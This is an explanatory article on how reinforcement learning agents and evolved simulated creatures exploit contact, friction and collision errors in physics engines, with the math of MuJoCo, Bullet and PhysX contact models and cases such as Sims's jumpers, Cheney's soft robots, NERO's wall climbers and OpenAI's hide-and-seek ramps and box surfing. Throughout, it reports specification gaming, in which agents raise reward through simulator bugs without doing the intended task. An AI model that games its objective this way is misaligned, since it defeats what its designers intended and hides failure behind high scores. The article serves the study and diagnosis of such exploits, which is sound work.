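# How reinforcement learning agents exploit contact, friction and collision errors in physics engines

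## How physics engines compute contact and friction

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards actions that earn more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Researchers do much of their robot training in simulation because real robots are slow and can break when they fall. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) estimates that training takes days or years of simulated time, which means billions of calls to a simulator.

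The core of such a simulator is a physics engine, software that computes the motion of simulated bodies in small time steps. MuJoCo, Bullet and PhysX are widely used examples. Contact is much harder to compute than free motion because the forces between touching bodies switch on and off abruptly, depend on one another, and come from microscopic processes that nobody can compute at the scale of a robot. Engines therefore approximate these forces, which makes bodies sink slightly into each other, slip where they should grip, or spring apart for no physical reason.

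An effect like this, which real bodies would not show, is called a contact artifact. Most artifacts do no harm, but if one raises the reward, training can favour behaviour that repeatedly produces it. Behaviour selected in this way is called a contact exploit. Whether a strange gait or grasp is a contact exploit depends on which errors the engine makes, how large they are and which setting controls them.

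### One time step

Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics*, divide a simulator into three routines: one computes how the jointed bodies would move if nothing touched them, one detects collisions, and one computes the contact dynamics. When a box falls onto a floor, the simulator runs all three in every time step.

In collision detection, the engine checks which bodies touch. A scene with n shapes has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could collide, so the engine first discards most of them with a quick test on bounding boxes. For each remaining pair, it computes a contact point, a contact normal (the direction straight out of the surface) and a signed distance φ. The distance is positive when the bodies are apart, zero when they touch and negative when they overlap. An overlap between two solid bodies is called penetration, or interpenetration,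 and its depth is −φ.

The engine runs these tests on the collision geometry, a set of simplified shapes that often differ from the shapes on the screen. According to the *Computation* chapter of MuJoCo's manual, the engine displays a hollow or notched mesh as the user supplied it but replaces it with its convex hull for collisions. A peg therefore cannot enter a cup unless the user builds the cup from several convex pieces. By default, MuJoCo also does not test a moving body against its parent in the chain of joints, and users can exclude other pairs. Bodies in an excluded pair pass through each other freely. Even tested pairs can yield poor contacts. Beker and colleagues cite Erleben's comparison of eight methods for generating contact points, none of which gave correct contacts in every test case. They add that the later force computation alone cannot make up for this.

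To compute the contact forces, the engine first works out the velocity each body would have at the end of the step without contact. In a 2-millisecond step, gravity alone adds about 0.02 m/s of downward velocity. A numerical routine called the contact solver then searches for forces that would make the motion obey the laws of contact. It has to treat many contacts together, because a push at one corner of the box changes the motion of the other corners.

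The motion update turns forces into movement. If a is the resulting acceleration, v the velocity, x the position and h the length of the step, the usual scheme is

v′ = v + h·a

x′ = x + h·v′

so that the new position already uses the new velocity.

The engine has to correct overlap because it checks for contact only at these separate instants. Suppose the box is falling at 2.5 m/s and is just above the floor when a step begins. No contact exists yet, so the floor exerts no force, and 2 milliseconds later the box is 5 mm inside it. Engines can reduce the problem by generating contacts early. According to *integration parameters*, a settings page for another engine, Rapier, contacts that exist before two bodies meet let the solver stop them exactly at the surface. The engine has to push out any remaining overlap during later steps, a correction called depenetration.

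### The laws that engines approximate

Let N be the normal force at a contact, T the force along the surface, v the sliding velocity, and μ the friction coefficient. The engine computes μ by combining the settings of the two surfaces.

The Signorini condition states that bodies neither penetrate nor pull on each other:

φ ≥ 0, N ≥ 0, φ·N = 0.

Because the product is zero, at least one of the two quantities must be zero, so bodies exert a contact force on each other only when they are exactly touching. Engines mostly use a velocity version of this law, in which touching bodies exert no force on each other once they are moving apart.

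Coulomb's law limits friction by the normal force:

|T| ≤ μ·N.

The combinations of N and T that satisfy this limit form a cone, called the friction cone, with its tip at the contact point. A 10 kg box presses on the floor with 98 N, so with μ = 0.5 it stays put until someone pushes it sideways with more than 49 N.

The principle of maximum dissipation fixes the direction of friction once the box moves. Of all the forces in the cone, friction is the one that removes the most energy, which means that it points straight against the sliding:

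T = −μ·N·v/|v|.

Together, the laws allow each contact to stick, slide or separate. The outcome depends on the velocity after the step, which depends on forces the solver has yet to find. Le Lidec and colleagues class this as a nonlinear complementarity problem, which is not convex and therefore hard to solve in general. It can also have many solutions. For example, the weight of a rigid table at rest can be divided among its four legs in many ways that all satisfy the laws.

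A standard MuJoCo contact with friction acts at a single point. Because a point has no area, the contact resists sliding but not twisting about the normal, so a block held between two fingertips could spin freely around the line joining them. MuJoCo's developers recommend adding torsional friction for soft fingers and report that it can make simulated grasps much more stable.

### What each formulation gives up

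One way out is to replace the round friction cone with a friction pyramid, usually four-sided. This turns the problem into a linear complementarity problem (LCP), for which direct solution methods have existed since the 1960s. Grip then depends on direction. In the version that Le Lidec and colleagues describe, each component of the sideways force has its own limit:

|Tx| ≤ μ·N and |Ty| ≤ μ·N.

With separate limits on the two friction components, the greatest friction force along an axis is μ·N, as Coulomb's law requires. Along the diagonal, both components can reach their limits at once, so the total is √2·μ·N, which is 41% too high. MuJoCo offers both a round cone and a pyramid that lies inside it. The pyramid's limit is |Tx| + |Ty| ≤ μ·N, which is correct along an axis but allows only μ·N/√2 along the diagonal, 29% too low. For the 10 kg box, the correct limit is 49 N in every direction.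 Along the diagonal, separate limits allow 69 N and MuJoCo's pyramid allows 35 N.

The pyramid also distorts the direction of friction. Maximum dissipation, applied to the outer pyramid, pushes the friction force into a corner. If a body slides 10 degrees off the x axis, real friction acts straight against its motion and slows it without turning it. The pyramid instead applies the full μ·N against the motion along each axis. Because the motion in y is much smaller, it dies out first, and the path bends towards the x axis. A pyramid with more sides reduces the error but requires more computation. Four sides remain common. The Genesis engine, for example, builds its friction pyramid from four constraints per contact pair, according to Genesis' *Rigid Collision Resolution*.

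MuJoCo and Drake, another robotics simulator, use a different simplification. They relax the no-penetration law so that the whole problem becomes a convex optimisation, a kind of problem in which every local optimum is also the global one and for which reliable algorithms exist. The relaxation ties lifting to sliding. If u is the speed at which two bodies separate, the exact law for the end of a step is φ + h·u ≥ 0. The relaxed law, in its basic time-stepping form, is

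φ + h·u ≥ h·μ·|v|,

and the contact can push until this holds. A body that slides at constant height has u = 0, so it glides at a distance of

φ = h·μ·|v|,

the step length times the friction coefficient times the sliding speed. With a step of 2 milliseconds, a coefficient of 1 and a speed of 1 m/s, the gap is 2 mm. At 0.1 m/s it shrinks to 0.2 mm, and a contact that sticks has no gap.

While the body rises towards that height, the touching pair separates at speed u = μ·|v|, so the normal force does work on the body at the rate N·μ·|v|. Friction removes energy at the same rate, so a contact that slides under full friction dissipates no energy during the rise.

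Specialists disagree about how much this matters. MuJoCo's developers accept that force and separation can occur together in their model, but call the effects numerically small. They argue that the objection depends on assuming perfectly hard bodies, and that an object resting in a dent in a soft surface really would rise a little when pushed sideways. This argument is reasonable for a rubber sole but weaker for a steel peg, whose real dents are far shallower than 2 mm. Le Lidec and colleagues leave open whether the artifact rules the method out for robotics, and note that smaller steps and lower sliding speeds shrink it. In MuJoCo, a contact exerts force only while the distance is below a setting named margin. With a margin of zero, the effect lifts a sliding body out of its overlap with the surface but does not hold it above the surface.

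MuJoCo softens friction too. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, list two artifacts that other researchers have observed in the engine: objects that glide at a distance from a surface, and viscous slip, in which a contact creeps even though the sideways force is below Coulomb's limit. MuJoCo's optional noslip pass recomputes the friction forces as if friction were hard. Its developers describe the pass as an ad hoc correction that can make models with many interacting contacts unstable.

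RaiSim, one of the first simulators used to train policies that worked on real four-legged robots, restores the no-penetration law for sliding contacts and keeps the round friction cone. However, it does not enforce the maximum dissipation principle, and it must predict which contacts will slide before computing the forces, so the prediction can be wrong.

Errors also come from stopping a solver early. The most common routine, projected Gauss-Seidel (PGS), adjusts the force at one contact at a time, treating the others as fixed, and repeats this over all the contacts. Acosta and colleagues note that Bullet's version returns an intermediate result when it reaches a maximum number of passes, so a stack of boxes or a tight grasp can finish a step with the contact laws still violated. Le Lidec and colleagues found that PGS also tends to create internal forces, which squeeze or stretch an object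 without moving it and would not match the readings of a real force sensor. A reward that depends on contact force would include the same error.

### Correcting overlap

Engines differ in how they handle penetration. An engine that uses hard contact does not allow overlap and immediately removes any that occurs, while one that uses soft contact allows some overlap and removes it gradually.

A common tool in engines that aim at hard contact is the Baumgarte correction. In place of a separation speed of at least zero, the solver enforces a speed in proportion to the depth of the overlap. To remove a fraction b of a depth d within one step of length h, that speed must be

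b·d/h.

For the box that ended its step 5 mm inside the floor, with h = 2 milliseconds and b = 0.2, the correction speed is 0.2 × 0.005/0.002 = 0.5 m/s. With b = 1 it is 2.5 m/s, as fast as the box fell.

Unless the engine keeps this correction out of the body's stored velocity, the box keeps moving at the added velocity after the overlap is gone. The contact can only push, so only gravity slows the box. At 0.5 m/s it rises a little over 1 cm, and at 2.5 m/s about 32 cm. Lifting a 1 kg box out of a 5 mm overlap would take 0.05 joules of work, but the correction with b = 1 gives it about 3.1 joules of kinetic energy. A policy rewarded for height or speed can use this extra energy to increase its reward.

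Halving the time step halves the gliding gap of the convex relaxation, but it also doubles the correction speed for a given penetration depth and a given b. If the overlap comes from fast approach, its depth also halves, which cancels the increase. Overlap from badly placed parts or faulty collision geometry stays as deep as before, so the engine pushes the bodies apart twice as fast.

Some engines limit the correction. Rapier tolerates a small overlap and caps the speed at which its solver pushes bodies apart, so that a deep penetration does not throw them apart at high speed. The default cap is 3.0 in the engine's normalised units. Without a cap, the solver would push bodies apart at 10 m/s to correct an overlap of 20 mm at b = 1 and h = 2 milliseconds.

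### How deep a body rests in MuJoCo

MuJoCo's contacts are soft by design, and a body at rest under load always overlaps its support. The depth follows from two equations in the manual. For a single contact, the acceleration a along the normal is a blend of two others:

a = p·a_ref + (1 − p)·a₀.

Here a₀ is the acceleration the body would have without the contact, a_ref is the one that the contact model aims for, and p is the impedance, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly the contact acts. (The manual writes it as d, which already stands for depth above.) The target acceleration is that of a spring and damper:

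a_ref = −c·u − k·φ,

with damping c, stiffness k and separation speed u. Acosta and colleagues give the same relation as an approximate description of the engine. It is exact only when contacts do not influence one another and when MuJoCo's estimate of the inertia at the contact is correct.

Now press a body of mass m against a surface with a total force F. Without the contact it would accelerate into the surface at F/m, so a₀ = −F/m. At rest both a and u are zero, and φ equals −d. The blend becomes 0 = p·k·d − (1 − p)·F/m, which gives

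d = (1 − p)·F/(p·k·m).

Penetration depth is proportional to the force and is zero only at p = 1, which MuJoCo does not allow. Users can make the impedance rise with depth, and depth then grows more slowly at first.

The contact behaves approximately like a damped spring, with its time constant and damping ratio set by solref. *MuJoCo Integration*, a page on using MuJoCo inside the simulation package Newton, gives the defaults as 0.02 seconds and 1.0. A damping ratio of 1.0 means critical damping, for which p·k is one divided by the square of the time constant, here 2,500 per second squared. If p is 0.95, for example, a body resting under its own weight has F/m = 9.81 m/s² and sinks 0.2 mm, too little to notice. An additional 5 N pushes a 0.1 kg block about 1 mm deeper. With 50 N instead, the depth is about 10 mm, enough for a fingertip to disappear into a small object.

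Under MuJoCo's formula, the depth to which a given force pushes an object into a surface depends on the object's mass. The same 50 N pushes a 0.1 kg block ten times deeper than a 1 kg block, whereas a real rubber pad yields by an amount that depends on the force, whatever the mass of the object on top of it. The units that Acosta and colleagues report for contact stiffness are consistent with this, as they use newtons per metre for Drake and Bullet but newtons per kilogram per metre for MuJoCo. MuJoCo's developers describe the resting depth at critical damping as independent of the effective mass under a constant load. By the formula, this holds for gravity, which gives every mass the same acceleration, but not for a fixed force from a motor.

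Soft contact is realistic in principle, as MuJoCo's developers argue, but Le Lidec and colleagues object that MuJoCo scales the softness to the system's inertia for numerical convenience, without a physical justification. Their objection is a good one, since the manual itself presents the scaling as a way to obtain sensible and intuitive parameters. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 learning methods for robot hands, concludes that penetration depth depends on the chosen compliance, not on the engine.

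The time step does not appear in the formula, so a smaller step alone leaves the depth unchanged. Halving the time constant cuts the depth to a quarter. The step still limits how short the constant can be, because a contact spring that is too stiff for the step makes bodies rebound. In September 2026 the developers added an integrator whose default safety setting replaces any such spring with the stiffest one that does not cause a rebound.

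### MuJoCo, Bullet and PhysX compared

Defaults change between versions, so a description of an engine needs a date. MuJoCo used PGS as its default solver until the developers replaced it with one based on Newton's method. Le Lidec and colleagues listed MuJoCo in 2023 as relying on an external library, libccd, for collision detection. By September 2026, the manual described libccd as a legacy alternative to MuJoCo's own routine. An old exploit may therefore stop working in a new version even if nobody tried to remove it.

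| Engine and date of description | Formulation | Overlap correction | Solver | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo (manual, September 2026) | Convex relaxation with soft contact; round cone or inner pyramid | Spring and damper in the target acceleration; a loaded contact keeps some overlap | Newton's method by default; conjugate gradient and PGS as options | Time constant and damping ratio (solref), impedance (solimp), margin, cone type, noslip passes |
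| Bullet (Acosta and colleagues, 2021) | Mixed LCP, a generalisation of the LCP, for rigid contact with Coulomb friction | Baumgarte correction with a linear spring and damper | PGS with a maximum number of passes | Friction coefficient, contact stiffness and damping, maximum number of passes |
| PhysX (Le Lidec and colleagues, 2023) | LCP with a friction pyramid | – | PGS by default | Number of solver passes |

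The tables of Le Lidec and colleagues classify PhysX by formulation and solver but not by how it treats overlap, so that cell is empty. They also place Bullet in the same family as PhysX. Errors in this family and in MuJoCo come from different sources. When the solver in a hard-contact engine stops before it converges, it tends to leave some overlap, and the engine then adds velocity to push the bodies apart. MuJoCo solves its contact problem accurately, but the problem itself already includes overlap and creep.

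### Telling an exploit from an artifact

Every policy trained in these engines touches things and so encounters contact artifacts. A video of a hand half inside a block shows only that an artifact occurred. Calling the behaviour a contact exploit requires answers to three questions.

The reward formula and a comparison of scores with and without the artifact show whether it increased the agent's reward. Suppose the formula rewards the height of the block, and the hand's fingers sink into the block as they lift it. If fingers that stayed on the surface would have dropped the block, the overlap increased the reward. If the hand would have lifted the block just as well without sinking in, the overlap is a simulation error that didn't affect the reward.

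An untrained policy that flails at random also produces overlaps and kicks, so their presence alone does not show that training selected them. If training did select a behaviour, the behaviour becomes more frequent or more precise as training goes on, and more so in runs where it increases the reward than in runs where it does not. Many published cases offer only a finished policy and an anecdote, so whether training selected the behaviour remains partly open.

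An experimenter can test for an exploit by changing the engine setting that the formulas link to the behaviour and checking whether the behaviour vanishes. If an agent exploits direction-dependent grip, the behaviour should disappear with a round friction cone, or turn with the pyramid if the experimenter rotates its axes. Gliding should shrink in proportion to the time step. A launch out of an overlap should weaken with a smaller b or a lower speed cap. In MuJoCo, how far fingers sink should depend on the impedance and time constant but hardly on the time step.

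This last test has two versions, which can give different answers. Running the finished policy under the new setting shows whether its success depended on the old one. A brittle policy may fail after any change, so it helps to compare the result with the effect of an unrelated change of similar size. Retraining from scratch under the new setting shows whether the exploit was the easiest route to reward or only one of several. A policy that learns to step properly once sliding no longer works is the clearest evidence that the setting was the cause.

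## Evolved creatures propelled by collision errors

Researchers in artificial evolution encountered contact exploits long before reinforcement learning became a common way to train simulated robots. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random designs and scores each one with a formula called the fitness function. It replaces the low scorers with altered copies of the high scorers, and repeats the process over many generations. Fitness serves as the reward, and selection over generations replaces training, so individuals need not learn during their lives. The algorithm often changes the body as well as the controller, so an exploit can depend on a creature's shape.

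Most of these stories circulated by word of mouth until Lehman, Clune and colleagues published a collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). The organisers asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and printed 32 first-hand accounts. In three of them, creatures or robots moved by exploiting errors in simulated contact with themselves, the ground or a wall.

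### Sims's jumping creatures

*Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) showed animated creatures made of rectangular blocks and evolved for tasks such as swimming, walking and jumping. A small network of computing units turned each creature's sensor readings into forces at its joints. Sims typically used populations of 300, kept the best fifth of each generation and ran 50 to 100 generations. For jumping, he could score a creature by the maximum height of its lowest part above the ground.

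According to Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include Sims, some creatures bred for jumping struck the corners of two body parts together in a particular way. This triggered an error in the code for collision detection and response, which threw the whole creature into the air. (Sims's swimmers exploited errors in numerical integration, not contact.)

A real body cannot lift itself like this. When two of its parts collide, they push on each other equally in opposite directions, so the total momentum stays the same. Sims's code must either have given the two parts unequal pushes or have added energy that drove the creature off the ground. With an unbalanced upward push of 6 newton-seconds, a 2 kg creature would leave the ground at 3 m/s and rise 46 cm. Corners are a likely place for such an error because two colliding corners lack the obvious contact normal that two flat faces share,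 so the code has to pick a direction.

Sims's technical papers from 1994 do not describe the corner jump. They report several simple jumpers and include a general warning that energy-leaking bugs "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures", which the literary scholar Hayles quotes in *The Power of Simulation*. Sims also lists a video of outtakes with unexpected methods of cheating, but does not say what they are.

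In Hayles's version, creatures grew paddle-like limbs and moved by hitting themselves with them. She attributes this to a bug in how the simulator handled conservation of momentum. Unequal pushes between colliding parts would also violate conservation of momentum, so the two versions may describe the same bug. They could equally describe different bugs, since one version is about jumping and the other is about travel.

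Sims's published simulator was stricter than the early one that Lehman and colleagues describe. It shortened the time step whenever a new overlap exceeded a tolerance, and it replaced the early version's simple Euler integration with a method that estimates its own error. Sims also discarded creatures whose parts overlapped at the start and still overlapped after a short simulation meant to push them apart. This is consistent with their 2018 account, in which he fixed the bugs and the creatures then evolved other ways to move.

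### Cheney's soft robots

Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved soft robots built from small cubic cells. Some cells swell and shrink in a fixed rhythm, like muscle, while others are passive and either soft or hard. The robots have no sensors and so no policy, and evolution changes only which cells go where.

Lehman and colleagues describe simulated robots that evolved to exploit collision errors. To save computing time, the simulator estimated how long a time step each robot could tolerate. It treated robots with fewer cells as more stable and gave them longer steps. Over the generations, the robots shrank to a few cells. During a long step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator checked for a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, which added energy that no muscle cell had supplied and made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

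The simulator's published description gives a different rule for the time step. Hiller and Lipson (2012), in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects*, treat each cell as a point with mass and join neighbouring cells with elastic beams. The step h must satisfy

h < 1/(2π·ω), with ω = √(k/m),

where k is the stiffness of a beam and m is the smaller of the two masses it joins. The beam with the highest ω sets the limit for the whole body.

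This rule does not include the number of cells. Removing cells from a body made of one material leaves the step unchanged, although removing the stiffest cells from a body of mixed materials lengthens it. Cheney's early runs may have used a modified rule. Linking the step to the cell count has some physical basis, because the highest natural frequency of a row of identical cells rises as the row gets longer. But the effect is small, since two cells tolerate a step only 41% longer than a very long row does.

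The floor in this simulator is as stiff as the cell that touches it, because a stiffer floor would require shorter time steps. Hiller and Lipson acknowledge that this allows "significant floor penetration in some cases" but consider the resulting behaviour qualitatively appropriate. The approximation is reasonable for testing a handful of designs, but an evolutionary search scores so many bodies that it is likely to find the rare ones for which the approximation fails badly.

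### One bounce

A single cell can show where the extra energy comes from. Suppose there is no gravity or damping, the cell has a mass of 1 g, the floor has a stiffness of 3,000 N/m, and the simulation's time step is 1 millisecond. The cell reaches the floor at 0.5 m/s just as a step begins.

1. At the start of the first step there is no overlap, so the floor exerts no force. The cell travels 0.5 mm into the floor at its full speed.
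2. At the start of the second step the overlap is 0.5 mm, so the floor pushes up with 3,000 × 0.0005 = 1.5 N for the whole millisecond. This changes the velocity by 1.5 m/s, from 0.5 m/s downwards to 1.0 m/s upwards. The cell ends the step 0.5 mm above the floor.

The cell arrived with 0.125 millijoules of kinetic energy and left with 0.5. The gain of 0.375 millijoules is exactly the energy, ½·k·d², stored in a spring of this stiffness compressed by 0.5 mm. A real cell would slow down as it compressed the spring and stop after 0.29 mm. The simulated cell reached 0.5 mm without slowing down, so the spring then released energy that the cell had not lost in compressing it.

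A cell's energy after a bounce depends on when it meets the floor. If it lands partway through a time step, it may leave with as little as a quarter of its original energy. Averaged over all timings, it leaves with 1.75 times its original energy, so repeated bounces tend to add energy. A body of several cells would gain less, partly because its internal beams become unstable at such a long time step. With half the stiffness, two joined cells remain stable, and one cell can gain at most 56% from the floor.

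Under Hiller and Lipson's rule, the time step for the original cell would have to be shorter than 0.09 milliseconds. Each bounce would then add or remove at most about 0.6% of the cell's energy. The vigorous drifting Lehman and colleagues describe is hard to explain with such a small error, which is another reason to think the early runs used a different rule.

Friction probably turned the bouncing into travel. Hiller and Lipson's simulator applies Coulomb friction to each cell that touches the floor. A lopsided body tips when the floor pushes it up. It can push off sideways while the normal force is large, then move freely once it leaves the ground.

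### Three repairs

Cheney's team increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed the time-step calculation to reduce penetration.

More damping would not have been enough, because damping reliably removes energy only when the time step is short. *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Multimaterial 3D-Printed Objects* (Hiller and Lipson, 2014) describes a collision damping ratio that users can set anywhere from zero to critical damping. If the simulator computes the damping force from the speed at the start of a step, critical damping pushes the sinking cell in the example upwards with a further 1.7 N, and the cell leaves the floor at 2.7 m/s instead of 1.0 m/s.

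A larger minimum size excludes the bodies that received the longest steps, but the floor would still propel any cell that sank too far in one step. The new time-step calculation addresses the cause directly and also makes the damping work as intended.

### NERO's wall climbers

*NeuroEvolving Robotic Operatives*, or NERO, is a 2005 video game in which robots evolve while people play. Players put up walls so that the robots will learn to walk around obstacles. Lehman and colleagues report that during development, the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls and over the top. A little-known bug in the game engine, Torque, made this possible. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots went around the walls.

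The account does not identify the faulty routine, so this exploit, unlike Cheney's, cannot be traced to a particular contact setting. The cause could be an overlap correction that pushed a robot up instead of out of the wall, or code that mistook part of the wall for ground.

### Reward, selection and repair

In all three cases the behaviour could raise fitness. Sims rewarded height. *Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013), the published soft-robot experiment, scored each robot by how far its centre of mass moved over ten cycles of muscle action, so a robot shaken along by the floor would score as well as one that walked the same distance. NERO's climbers avoided a detour, though how much this helped their fitness depended on the goals the player had set. Nobody published scores with and without the artifact for any of the three.

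An absurd behaviour can achieve high fitness without exploiting a contact error. Sims's first land creatures grew tall and fell over, which gave them a high average speed. The fall was physically realistic, so better collision code would not have prevented it. Sims instead let the creatures collapse before he began measuring their speed.

The best evidence of selection comes from Cheney's robots, because their bodies became smaller, which lengthened the time step. Small bodies might have had some other advantage, but the published experiment gives little sign of one, since its robots had more cells in runs without a size penalty than in runs with penalties. In NERO, the wiggle appeared consistently, which makes a lucky accident unlikely. For Sims's jumpers, the only support is the argument that a creature would rarely hit the right corners at the right angle by chance. None of the accounts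 shows how common the behaviour was from one generation to the next.

Bouncing alone is also poor evidence that a robot is exploiting a collision error. Cheney and colleagues describe a gait they call Jitter, in which a robot moves forward by bouncing its back section up and down. It evolved only in runs that penalised cells, muscle or connections between cells. Cheney and colleagues present it as an ordinary gait and do not mention the earlier exploit or its repairs. Muscle cells could produce such a bounce without a collision error, and only a rerun with a shorter time step would show whether they did.

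Fixing the bugs came closest to testing whether they caused these ways of moving. Sims's creatures and the NERO robots both found other ways to move once the bugs were gone. Because evolution continued under the corrected code, this resembles retraining a policy under a new setting. But the fixes were not controlled experiments, and nobody reports comparing them with an unrelated change to the engine. Cheney's team made three changes, and the account does not separate their effects.

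These exploits are hard to doubt, because the accounts come from people who were there and Lehman and colleagues describe the collection as fact-checked. The explanations are less certain, particularly for Sims's creatures, because the detailed account came 24 years after the experiments. The organisers also chose the anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection, so we can't tell from them how often evolution produces contact exploits.

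The soft-robot case is the easiest to test because Cheney and colleagues archived all their evolved robots, along with the source code and parameter settings. Another team could restore a time step that depends on the number of cells and evolve new robots under it. Rerunning the most successful ones with a shorter step would measure how much of their distance came from errors in simulating contact with the floor.

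## Hide-and-seek agents that exploited ramps and walls

In 2019 OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning agents had exploited errors in MuJoCo while playing hide-and-seek. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) tested whether competition between two teams would lead agents to use tools without being rewarded for it. The agents learned to use boxes and ramps, but some of their tricks worked only because of flaws in the simulated world. Two of these tricks, both involving ramps, probably relied on contact errors, though the best known, box surfing, did not.

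### The game

One to three hiders try to stay out of sight of one to three seekers. The arena contains three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and walls whose layout changes from game to game. Each agent is a sphere that moves by applying a force to itself along two horizontal axes and turns by applying a torque about the vertical axis. It can grab a nearby object, which binds the two together, and it can lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

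A game lasts 240 steps. The seekers cannot move during the first 96 steps and nobody earns a reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare. In each later step, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are hidden and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. Before penalties, a team's total reward therefore lies between −144 and +144.

An agent that goes outside an 18-metre square receives a reward of −10. If this applies at every step, staying outside is never worthwhile, because a hider would get −9 there even when hidden, compared with −1 inside in full view. In the main version of the game, the penalty applies to agents but not objects, so hiders lose nothing when a ramp ends up outside the square, but a seeker that goes to fetch it is penalised.

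The agents learned by self-play, with the current policy controlling both teams, so the opponents improved together. OpenAI updated the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm that makes successful actions more likely but limits the size of each change. The journalist Thor Benson reports in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek* that the agents played nearly 500 million games in five days, with about 4,000 running at once.

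At first the hiders only ran and the seekers only chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build forts by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the fort and jump in. After another 10 million games, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building the fort.

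### Box surfing

After 380 million games, the seekers began to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp onto the box, grab the box beneath them and ride it to the fort. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their fort. Baker and colleagues had expected the contest to end before either strategy appeared.

Surfing works because an agent can apply its movement force whether or not it is touching the ground. A person standing on a crate cannot drive it across a room by walking on top of it, because the feet push the crate backwards as hard as the crate pushes the person forwards. The agent's force has no such counterpart. It acts like a rope that pulls the agent from outside, and because the agent has bound itself to the box, the rope pulls the box too. If the agent has mass m and the box mass M, the pair starts to slide once the force exceeds

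μ·(m + M)·g,

where μ is the friction coefficient between box and floor and g the acceleration of gravity. Contact enters only through this limit, and an engine that obeyed Coulomb's law exactly would give the same one.

Changing how the agent's movement action applies force would stop box surfing, but improving the contact solver would not. If the simulator also applied an equal and opposite force to whatever the agent stands on, the two forces would cancel and the box would stay in place. The description of the released code, OpenAI's *multi-agent-emergence-environments*, treats grabbing and locking as game rules that programmers add around the simulated world, separately from its objects.

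DeepMind (2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. This includes exploiting simulator bugs, but DeepMind argues that the deeper problem is a failure of abstraction, in which the designers' assumptions about the simulated world are wrong. Box surfing fits this view well, since the engine behaved as the designers had specified.

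Baker and colleagues count surfing and the defence against it as two of the six strategies that make up their main result. In their closing discussion, they also list surfing among unwanted behaviours that exploit inaccuracies in the design of the environment. Without the flaw that allowed surfing, the same runs might have stopped at four strategies.

Another exploit came from the reward and needed no contact error. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reports that without a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run with it endlessly. A hider that keeps running behind a box stays out of sight. Even inside the boundary, single hiders in arenas without walls learned to run away and use boxes as movable shields.

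### What OpenAI reported about the ramps

OpenAI wrote in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-agent Interaction*, its post about the experiment, that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit the environment or the physics engine. According to Packt Hub's summary, for example, hiders "abuse contact physics and remove ramps from the play area", and seekers launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

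The seekers' launch is better documented than the hiders' exploit. OpenAI described the launch in a tweet of 17 September 2019, which The Sociable, a technology news site, reproduced. The evidence for the hiders' exploit is second-hand, and the accounts differ. Benson, who interviewed Baker, writes in his own words that the agents pushed ramps through the outside walls at certain angles. Hackaday's *Hide and Seek AI Shows Emergent Tool Use* (2021) describes the hiders throwing the ramps out of the playfield. Passing through a wall requires a deep overlap, but a ramp that flies out must have gained speed, perhaps from the correction of a shallow overlap.

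Hiders may have removed some ramps without exploiting a contact error. Baker and colleagues varied whether the arena had outer walls, and without them a hider could push a ramp over the boundary. They mention "inaccuracies of the physics simulations" in a single sentence and give no example, so it is unclear whether hiders removed some ramps this way.

### Could a ramp sink through a wall?

Neither the paper nor the press accounts explain what caused the ramp exploits, so the explanation below is a reconstruction. The paper also doesn't give masses, forces or contact settings, so the calculation assumes MuJoCo's default time constant of 0.02 seconds, critical damping, an impedance of 0.95 and invented sizes. Anyone with the released code could replace these with the real values.

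With these settings, the formula for the resting depth of a loaded MuJoCo contact becomes

d = 0.00002 s² × F/m,

where F is the force that presses the ramp against the wall and m is now the mass of the ramp. Suppose one hider pushes hard enough to accelerate a free ramp at 10 m/s². Against the wall, the ramp sinks in by 0.2 mm. Three hiders pushing together achieve 0.6 mm. Pushing at one end helps, because the end of a long, thin body accelerates four times as fast as its middle would under the same force through the centre. That brings the depth to 2.4 mm.

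The ramp has to go much deeper to escape. Suppose the engine separates overlapping bodies along the shortest way out, the ramp is 1 m long, and the wall is tall and 10 cm thick. The engine would then push the ramp back into the arena until the ramp was 55 cm in, and push it out the other side beyond that point. By the formula, a steady push to that depth would have to be strong enough to accelerate a free ramp at 27,500 m/s², about 2,800 times the acceleration of gravity. A thinner wall would hardly reduce the force needed, since most of the 55 cm comes from the length of the ramp.

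A run-up takes the ramp deeper than a steady push. For a critically damped contact, a body that arrives at speed v sinks in by

v·τ/e

before it stops, where τ is the time constant and e is about 2.72. At 3 m/s this is 22 mm, nine times the depth from three hiders pushing at one end but still far short of 55 cm.

Softness alone could explain the exploit only if OpenAI had made the contacts much softer than the default. The penetration depth under a steady push grows with the square of the time constant, so a constant of 0.2 seconds would increase it from 2.4 mm to 24 cm. The depth after an impact grows in proportion to the constant, so it would increase from 22 mm to 22 cm. Hiders might then get a ramp through a wall by combining a run-up with a sustained push.

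A faulty contact normal is at least as likely an explanation, and it fits Benson's remark that only certain angles worked. If the arena's walls consist of several pieces, a ramp's corner can press into a joint between two of them. The collision routine may then compute a normal that points along the wall, or even out of the arena, in which case the engine would help push the ramp through. The failures in Erleben's comparison of contact-generation methods make such an error plausible.

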